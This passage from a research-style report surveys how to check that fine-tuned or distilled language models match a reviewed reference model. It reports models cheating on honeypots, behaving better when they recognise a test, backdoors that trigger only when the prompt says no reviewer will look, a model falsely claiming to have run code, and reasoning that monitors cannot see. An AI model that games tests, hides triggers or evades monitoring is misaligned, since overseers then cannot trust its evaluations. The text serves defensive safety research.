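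But the average had also changed, and the evaluations missed that too. Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a score for the finished task can hide them. The remedy for the stray characters was a better measurement, a check that the company added to its release process. The compiler fault depended on batch size, which a tester outside the company could not see or control, but which the company can treat as another input and vary on purpose.

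The 2026 case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming agent. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the agent handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users found the agent forgetful and repetitive.

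The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. Whether the missed difference counts as branching depends on the labels, which here are what the log records. If the log records only messages, a session resumed after a long break looks the same as one without a break, yet the two continue differently. If it also records the time of each message, the break is visible, and the problem is instead an untested input, because triggering the bug required someone to leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Anthropic also says that an unrelated change to the display had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

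On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words of text between tool calls. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The original suite lacked the tasks that revealed the drop, and it may also have had too few tasks to detect one that small. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, reliably detecting a fall of three percentage points takes roughly 3,000 independent tasks on each version.

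### Models that recognise tests

Comparing two models in a test is useful only if they differ by about the same amount in real use. That condition fails if the modified model is better than the reference model at recognising tests and behaves better when it recognises one. An informal experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how large the error can be. The experiment used a honeypot (a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat) with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

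| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats 23 percentage points less often than the older one without the line and 46 points less often with it, so announcing the test doubles the apparent improvement. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, as the experiment took only a couple of days and the figures come from one environment.

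Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research saw test recognition in Chinese models rise within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.

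The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the question of whether it was being tested, not how often it could tell a test from real use. A certifier needs to know how often the model raises that question in tests and in real use, and how doing so affects its behaviour.

The effect of evaluation awareness is the less studied of the two. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures for its automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds almost nothing in Anthropic's published assessment about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

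*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

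Test recognition can make a model look worse than it is as well as better, so a certifier can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse. A modified model could also beat the reference model merely by guessing the purpose of each test more accurately. The suite again misses the difference because of untested inputs, since it doesn't include the situations that the model takes for real.

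A tester can run both models with and without an announcement, as peralice did, and see whether the announcement affects them equally. This detects the problem only if the unannounced version is convincing, because the announcement adds no information if a model has already recognised the test. For this reason, AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment, based on Petri, an open-source program for alignment evaluations.

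### Where to search

The best-supported starting point is to test cues that resemble the training data. The tester lists what the fine-tuning examples have in common, including their subject, format, system prompt and any stated purpose, then adds each feature to ordinary safety questions without changing anything else. Dubiński and colleagues found their effects this way, using pairs such as "bored on a road trip" and "bored on a fishing trip". The reference model has to answer the same pairs, because a cue might make any model behave oddly. The cues should also include instructions that share a few words with the training prompts but mean the opposite.

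Collecting 100 answers for each combination of ten cues and eight questions gives 8,000 answers per model, which is manageable. The method requires access to the data, so an outside tester may be unable to use it. A distilled model's training examples may also contain no visible sign of a trait that they pass on.

Long conversations need their own tests because a suite of single questions cannot show a model becoming more agreeable over 50 messages, or losing track of its reasons after a break. The tester can simulate a user who keeps pressing the same mistaken belief, and score the replies at several points rather than only at the end. The tester can also resume a saved session after a simulated two-hour delay, which would have triggered the fault in Claude Code. These suggestions are based on the incidents, and neither company has published how many faults such tests find.

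Testing on recorded conversations avoids much of the guesswork about which inputs to try. A developer can take a random sample of past conversations, cut each off before one of the model's replies, and have both the original and the modified model write that reply. A statistical bound from such a sample applies to the distribution people care about, at least for single replies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation of deployment among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

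Recorded conversations are biased, however, because the reference model wrote the earlier replies. Some of those users would have responded differently to a sycophantic modified model. Letting the modified model continue for many turns with a simulated user reduces this problem, and a limited release with good monitoring reduces it further. Privacy also limits this method. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its 2025 investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported.

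The most direct approach is to search automatically for prompts on which the two models disagree:

1. Start with prompts from the safety suite, the training data and real use.
2. Have another model write variations of each.
3. Run both models several times on every variation, and measure the difference in the behaviour that matters, such as refusal.
4. Keep the variations with the largest differences, and return to step 2.
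5. Test the final list again with fresh samples.

This kind of search has worked well in image recognition. *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues (2017), altered images until several networks trained for the same task disagreed about them. It calculated which small changes to an image would make the networks' outputs differ more, and on average it found an input that exposed an error within a second on a laptop. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so searches on language models have to rely more on trial and error.

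The search can still favour promising prompts. Judging by the quantized decision models, these are prompts on which the reference model is unsure, such as requests that it refuses only some of the time. It is sensible to start with these prompts but not to stop there, because a cue may change the modified model's answers to questions that the reference model answered consistently.

The retest in step 5 is essential. Suppose two identical models each comply with a certain kind of request 10% of the time, and the search runs 1,000 such requests ten times on each model. By chance alone, the models will appear to differ by 40 percentage points or more on about ten of the requests, and a search that keeps the largest differences will keep those requests.

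A disagreement that persists on retest refutes any claim that the models behave identically. It doesn't settle whether they agree within a given margin, because the search looks for unusual prompts and its success rate doesn't estimate how often users will meet them. To judge whether they do, the tester has to describe the kind of prompt that causes the disagreement, find out how common it is in recorded use, and sample fresh prompts of that kind. If the harm would be severe enough, even a very rare disagreement may be reason to refuse the certificate.

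## Checking a distilled model against its teacher

Distillation trains a student to agree with its teacher, but only on certain prompts and in certain respects. The rest of the student's behaviour can differ, so a distilled model is not necessarily easier to certify than a fine-tuned one.

### What distillation matches

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compare three common methods:

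- In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes an answer to each prompt, and the student learns to make that exact text more likely.
- In reverse-KL distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token.
- In generalised distillation, the student writes part of the training text itself and the teacher supplies the probabilities for it, so the student also learns from its own mistakes.

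Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If T(x | h) and S(x | h) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x after transcript h, then, summing over all tokens x,

forward KL = Σ T(x | h) · ln(T(x | h) / S(x | h))

reverse KL = Σ S(x | h) · ln(S(x | h) / T(x | h))

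Forward and reverse KL are both zero exactly when the two models' probabilities are equal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL gives more weight to options that the teacher supports, while reverse KL penalises the student for options that are unlikely under the teacher. If the probability of an approval request is 1% for the teacher and one in a million for the student, the forward KL is about 0.082 and the reverse KL only 0.010. If the student instead does something 1% of the time that the teacher does one time in a million, the forward KL is about 0.010 and the reverse KL 0.082. Training with reverse KL therefore does more to prevent new behaviour than to preserve a rarely used safeguard, and one-way simulation has the same bias.

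If either divergence were zero after every possible transcript, the teacher and student would be bisimilar as bare models. Real training only makes the divergence small on average, over transcripts that begin with the chosen prompts. Sequence-level distillation guarantees even less, because it makes the student likely to reproduce one recorded trace per prompt but doesn't fix the probabilities of the teacher's other answers. Equality of traces on a sample is much weaker even than trace equivalence.

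Developers also save computation by comparing the two models on only some tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point. If the teacher would hand over to a person 5% of the time, but the token that starts the handover ranks 17th for the student, the training loss omits that token.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher. A student can keep its teacher's benchmark score and still lose the ability to recover from its own errors, recognise when it doesn't know an answer, or refuse the right requests. One study that Wang cites found that distilled programming models differed from their teachers by up to 62% in ways that accuracy scores did not show.

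A student model that scores better doesn't necessarily agree more with its teacher. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and raised the average performance of the smallest by up to 10%. On mathematics problems, however, they found no significant correlation between how well a student did and how often it gave the teacher's answer. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that no student agreed with its teacher on every test item, even in self-distillation, where both have the same design.

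Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement", in which they would name the abilities that matter for the intended use, report how the student performs on inputs that stress each one, and justify any losses. Like the list of required steps in modal refinement, the statement protects only what someone thought to include.

### Similar habits in tool use

Two agents that complete the same task may behave alike only because the task leaves them little choice. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure only the similarity that the task doesn't force. They count a tool as mandatory if every model that succeeded at a task used it, and as optional if only some did.

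Two measures compare the agents' behaviour. For response pattern similarity, a language model divides each run into stages, such as identifying the customer or confirming a change, and scores how alike two agents' messages are from 1 to 5. Action graph similarity is the average of three percentages, which compare the agents' choices of optional tools, their reuse of one tool's output in later calls, and habits such as checking the result after making a change.

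Yang and colleagues tested 18 models from eight providers on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, with 50 tasks in each area. They compared every model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode. Some of the results were:

| Model compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Action graph similarity | Response pattern similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 84.3% | 3.87 |
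| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 71.5% | 2.87 |

Moonshot's Kimi-K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's choice of optional tools more closely than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (82.6% against 81.0%). Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of inherited behaviour. Similar training data could also explain it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

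To check the measures against a known case, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 200 of Claude's runs. Its action graph similarity to Claude rose from 59% to 72%, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 64% to 59%. On a standard measure of graph similarity, its scores against both models rose by about 20 points. This is good evidence that the new measure detects a particular teacher's habits, but it comes from one pair that the researchers made themselves. They acknowledge that they have not tested a publicly deployed pair with a confirmed distillation relationship, because the known students use tools too poorly.

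A high score would also be weak support for a certificate. Yang and colleagues compare checking habits using cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions between the rates, not their size. Two agents get a perfect score on that part if one checks before changes, checks after them and retries after errors 90% of the time, and the other does each of these 10% of the time. The measures also use only recorded runs, so they miss differences in branching.

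### Relearning a removed skill

Even when two models' outputs match closely, the models can respond differently to further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models built for the purpose. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half of them English and half Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English half only. They then did two things:

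1. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages.
2. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the same probabilities.

In both cases the KL divergence fell close to zero, so all three models treated Korean text nearly the same way. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, but the student that had started from random weights learned it at about the same rate as the model that had never been trained on it. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models trained on arithmetic.

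Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers whose skill they had removed using three existing "unlearning" methods. Distilling these teachers into fresh weights again made relearning much slower, although one method gave weaker results in arithmetic. A version that needs less computation adds noise to the teacher's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also slowed relearning in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, tested on questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the model's general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower.

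These results are consistent with the proof that bare models with equal next-token probabilities are bisimilar, because the outputs matched only approximately, and only on the kinds of text that the researchers had used. More importantly, the proof describes a system whose only steps are tokens. If fine-tuning is also a possible step, the weights become part of the state, and the transcript is no longer enough to identify that state. Two models could then be bisimilar under the token-only description but not under the one that includes training. A certificate for a model with published weights, or one that customers can fine-tune, has to use the description that includes training.

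### Further training as a test

A tester can fine-tune the distilled model and its teacher on the same examples of an unwanted skill and compare how fast they learn it. Measuring how much the weights have changed can't replace this test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a large change can falsely suggest that a removed skill will stay removed.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use further training to look for hidden triggers. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by not mentioning an obvious danger, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other model behaved well in either case. Ten attacks, with 100 answers to each, failed to distinguish the models in a pair.

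The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, while updating only a randomly chosen 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its partner. The test depends on limiting the parameters, because updating too many teaches the behaviour to both models and updating too few teaches it to neither.

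The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but finding prompts that bring this out took a large automated search. Kane and colleagues trained the model through a LoRA adapter, and updating 5% of the adapter was enough to reach 64% of the level seen when they updated all of it. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found, the figure was 0%.

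To interpret such results, a tester needs a similar model without the hidden behaviour, and the reference model can often serve. The comparison is harder for a distilled student, which may be much smaller than its teacher and may learn everything at a different speed. In that case, the tester should also train both models on harmless habits, as Kane and colleagues did with answering in Greek and mentioning birds, and compare how quickly the models learn those habits with how quickly they learn the unwanted behaviour.

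The test needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't find a behaviour nobody has imagined. It also doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false alarms or misses the behaviour. An outside tester could in principle run it through a provider's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights, but the provider would have to let customers limit which parameters the training updates.

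### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data is a good way to guess what fine-tuning may have changed, but it works less well for distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any text moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's.

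Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more serious traits in *Beyond Owls*. Each student had the same base model as its teacher. Two learned from number sequences. The third learned from answers to general instructions, after the researchers removed every prompt and answer with words related to counting letters or spelling.

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
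|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name or no name |
| Tries to cheat in a chess game | Number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the base model |
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the base model |

The French answers matter most for a certificate, because the student acquired a hidden trigger from data that contained neither names nor French. The rate of French answers ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's finished text needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best.

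Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share their initial weights for behaviour to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls*, letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5%, compared with a control's 9.3%.

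*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models. They worked mostly with Pythia models of 160 million parameters and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, and the median increase was 0.8 points, though the largest was 61.1. When the students instead wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

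The evidence suggests that shared weights make the effect stronger and more reliable, but that it can still occur when the base models differ. The positive results come mainly from small models and harmless preferences. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they would in most commercial distillation.

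An inherited trait can also be easy to miss. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when given the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when given no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in a small model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A tester should therefore use the system prompt from training and also look for related traits.

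### Whether the teacher or the student's earlier version passed the review

If the teacher is the reference model, the greatest danger is that the student has lost something. Tests should therefore concentrate on the teacher's safeguards and on prompts unlike those used for distillation. A student trained from fresh weights is less likely to retain skills that the developer had only suppressed in the teacher. But if the review missed a hidden trigger in the teacher, the student may inherit a weaker form of it. A certificate could then be correct even though both models are unsafe, and the fault would be harder to find in the student. At the rates in *Beyond Owls*, a tester who happened to use female names would need two prompts to have a 99% chance of seeing a French answer from the teacher, but 18 prompts to have the same chance with the student.

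In other cases, the reference model is an earlier version of the student. A developer might take a reviewed model and train it on answers from a newer or more specialised teacher that nobody has reviewed. The student may gain traits that the review did not cover, and the risk is greatest when the teacher comes from the same base model as the student. Filtering the answers is not enough to prevent this. It helps to test the teacher first, list how it differs from the reference model, and look for each difference in the student. The student also keeps most of its old weights, so if the new training was meant to remove a skill, the certifier should check how quickly the skill returns.

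A control student can show whether a new behaviour came from the teacher. The developer trains a second copy of the reviewed model with the same prompts and settings, but on answers the reviewed model wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues used such controls in their letter-counting and chess experiments. If the unreviewed teacher's student starts to cheat and the control student doesn't, the extra training alone can't be the cause.

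## Adding evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests leave some inputs untried, but a proof could cover them all. A bisimulation is itself a proof, and anyone can check it pair by pair, as with the four pairs that related the small agent to its planning-and-acting version. Whoever checks the relation doesn't need to trust the person who found it, because a wrong relation fails at a specific pair and step.

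### What a relation between two networks would need

For two bare language models, the relation is easy to write down. It pairs the models' states after each transcript, as in the earlier proof that equal token probabilities imply bisimilarity. The hard part is checking that the probabilities really are equal after every transcript. A test on 1,000 transcripts checks 1,000 pairs, and it bears on the others only if somebody assumes that they are similar. Tests can refute the relation, but short of trying everything they can't establish it. (Chow's complete test suites avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the number of states.)

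When agents have hidden state, behavioural tests don't show which states to pair. The relation must match one agent's private notes with the other's, but two agents can produce the same output from very different notes. The information needed to match them has to come from the weights, the code and the stored data.

In simple cases, it is possible to check a relation from the weights alone. Each neuron in a neural network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2022), Pavithra Prabhakar defines a bisimulation between neurons of the same layer and uses it to shrink networks. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(2x − 1), and the next neuron multiplies their outputs by 3 and 4.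 One such neuron with an outgoing weight of 7 can replace both without changing the next neuron's output. Comparing a few weights is enough to confirm this for every input.

Trained networks contain few exact duplicate neurons, so merging them shrinks the network only a little. Prabhakar also defines an approximate bisimulation, which merges neurons that are merely similar and bounds the effect on the output. This suits a modified model that is a compressed copy of the reference model. It helps less with fine-tuning, which is meant to change what the network computes.

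### Proving that two networks agree within a margin

Formal equivalence checking looks for a proof that two networks agree on every input in a chosen region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish three claims:

- ε-equivalence: for every input in the region, the outputs differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every input in the region, both networks rank the same option first.
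- δ-Top-1 equivalence: both rank the same option first whenever the reference network gives that option a probability of at least δ.

The method follows the difference between the networks from layer to layer. Suppose the reference network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes 2 · ReLU(x), while the modified network computes 1.9 · ReLU(1.1x). Analysed separately, their outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 2.09, which would allow a difference of more than 2. Following the difference gives a much better bound:

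1. Before the ReLU, the modified network's value is larger by 0.1x, which is between 0 and 0.1.
2. ReLU never widens a gap, so afterwards the gap is still between 0 and 0.1.
3. The gap between the outputs is 1.9 times this gap, minus 0.1 times the reference neuron's value. It therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.19.

This proves equivalence within a margin of 0.2. The largest true difference is 0.09, so the networks also agree within 0.1, but these bounds are too loose to prove it. A tool would then split the range of x into smaller pieces and check each one. The bounds serve the same purpose as the relation in a bisimulation proof, because they hold at the input and every layer preserves them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a simpler example with two copies of one small network. Tracking the difference between the copies proves it is exactly zero,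 while analysing each copy separately does not.

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as earlier researchers had shown for ε-equivalence. If two networks disagree, a single input proves it and is quick to check. But every known method of proving that no such input exists can take exponentially longer as the networks grow. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

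In practice, proving equivalence is manageable for small networks. Teuber and colleagues tested their tool on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights or neurons removed. Some were ACAS Xu networks, which are for avoiding aircraft collisions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. On these, the tool proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best competing tool. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, it did so in 352 cases, compared with 175.

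A modified network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. If the reference network gives two options 0.51 and 0.49 and the modified network reverses them, the outputs are within 0.02 of each other but the decision has changed. Top-1 equivalence usually fails over a large region, because pruning nearly always changes some decisions. The version with a confidence threshold is easier to satisfy and fits the quantized decision models described earlier, where most changes came when the reference model was unsure. But the threshold would exclude requests that the reference model refuses only some of the time, where a small change may matter most for safety.

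Another way to weaken the claim is to allow exceptions. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, certify that a compressed network stays within the margin on at least a stated share of inputs. A worst-case check rejects both a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs and one that deviates on 10%, but their method can tell the two apart. However, the share refers to inputs drawn from a mathematical distribution, such as a uniform one over a small box around an example, so it is a poor guide to the share of real users affected.

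The scale has hardly changed. Li and colleagues used ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of comparing two runs of one network, using 817 test problems from similar collections plus one of traffic signs. Neither study tried to verify a language model, which has billions of weights. Even a proof about one token over a small region of inputs would not cover the rest of the conversation.

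Proofs about large models are more realistic when the weights stay the same and only the software changes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks. Related tools treat each program as a graph of operations and look for algebraic rules that turn one graph into the other. A developer could use such a check when moving a reviewed model to new software, since the move can introduce faults like Anthropic's compiler error. The check can't show that fine-tuning was harmless, because the fine-tuned weights define a different function.

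The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is pursuing an approach between proof and sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as estimating from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing to observe a failure in a sample. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple layered network with random weights and random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. To apply the approach to a trained language model, ARC still needs ways to detect the structure that training adds and to describe the inputs that real users send.

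### Comparing internal activity before and after fine-tuning

Most work on large models has a more modest goal, which is to find out what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same planted hidden triggers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by giving a fixed reply, bringing up a certain topic or complying with harmful requests. The methods had access to the original and fine-tuned models but not to the trigger or the training data. They compared three things:

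- the weights, by extracting the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer;
- the activations (the numbers that the layers pass on as the model runs), by averaging the change over ordinary text;
- the output probabilities, by finding which tokens fine-tuning had made more likely in ordinary text.

Each method produced ranked lists of words. If a trigger made the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top. The best method compared weights and translated the differences into words using an estimate of how each layer affects the final output. It ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

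On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. Traces of the hidden behaviour appeared in the model's predictions even on text without the trigger, so a tester could detect it from the token probabilities alone. In the other half of the settings, the researchers had penalised the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on clean inputs. The words that revealed the backdoor then fell far down the lists based on outputs and activations, while the best weight comparison was mostly unaffected.

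Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that connect them, makes a network's weights look very different without changing its function. This hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, but not from the other two. The reordered and original networks are bisimilar, so a large difference in weights is no evidence of a difference in behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they were signs of fine-tuning in general. The 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate, because the researchers had to know the telltale word in advance to calculate the score. An auditor would have to recognise the word in a long list of candidates.

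In other studies, an investigator has to describe how the model was changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), one AI agent saw readings of how activations had changed, while another had only sample outputs and a limited number of questions for both models. The agent with the internal readings did significantly better. The models in that study were trained narrowly, for example on a single false fact, which makes the change unusually easy to read.

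Comparing only outputs can miss what a model was fine-tuned to do. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two output-only methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Both reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. Few of the test prompts could have revealed it, and even on those it showed up rarely and inconsistently.

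Internal readings can help in such a case, but some still need the right inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations diverge. The gap widens at the end of a prompt containing the trigger, even if the model starts to misbehave only several tokens into its answer. A tester therefore still has to include the trigger, though without needing to recognise the bad behaviour. The method also requires a new fine-tuning run for every suspect model, and the study did not cover much larger models or ones that write long passages of reasoning.

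A newer approach translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agents with this tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark in which they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. A certifier should also check the descriptions this way before comparing those of two models.

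### How many samples an internal probe needs

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and reports whether some condition holds, such as whether a hidden trigger is active. Srivastava measures a probe's quality by

Q = (share of active cases that it flags) + (share of inactive cases that it leaves alone) − 1

A perfect probe has Q = 1, and one that guesses at random has Q = 0. According to Srivastava's theorem, to estimate the average harm in real use to within e, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

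18/(Q²e²) · ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from tests. For a probe that is right about 90% of active cases and 90% of inactive ones, Q = 0.8. An estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 61,700 samples of each kind. How rare the trigger is in tests doesn't enter the formula, which is what makes the result attractive.

One step of the proof corrects the average harm in flagged and unflagged cases for the probe's errors, but this correction is generally wrong. Suppose the trigger is active in 20% of real use and always leads to the worst outcome, so the true average harm is 20%. With the probe above, Srivastava's formula converges to about 11% as the tester collects more samples.

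The probe does support a more limited result, which is an estimate of how often the trigger is active in real conversations. If the probe flags a share f of them, the trigger is active in a share (f − false-alarm rate)/Q. If our probe flags 12% of conversations, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.10)/0.8, or 2.5%. About 1,150 samples from real use are enough to bring this estimate within 5 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, and about 28,800 bring it within 1 point.

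This calculation assumes that the tester knows the probe's error rates. If the false-alarm rate is 12% instead of 10%, then every alarm is false and the trigger is never active. The tester also needs examples of the active trigger to measure how often the probe catches it, but has none for an undiscovered trigger. The tester can measure error rates on planted triggers instead, but the undiscovered trigger may look different inside the model.

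The calculation also needs samples from real use, which Srivastava's output-only tester doesn't have. Much of the apparent advantage comes from those samples rather than the probe. A tester who could score the harm in 738 real conversations would know the average to within 5 points with 95% confidence, without looking inside the model. A probe is worth using when graders can't see the harm in the output, or when the harm happens only later. If the tester uses simulated conversations instead, any mismatch with real use adds to the error, by up to 10 points for a 10% mismatch.

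### The limits of interpretability in December 2026

A full account of how a model works could in principle supply the missing relation, or show where none exists. Nobody has such an account for a leading model, and the main research groups no longer prioritise getting one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking models into components people can understand to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

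One reason to look inside the model is that outputs may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

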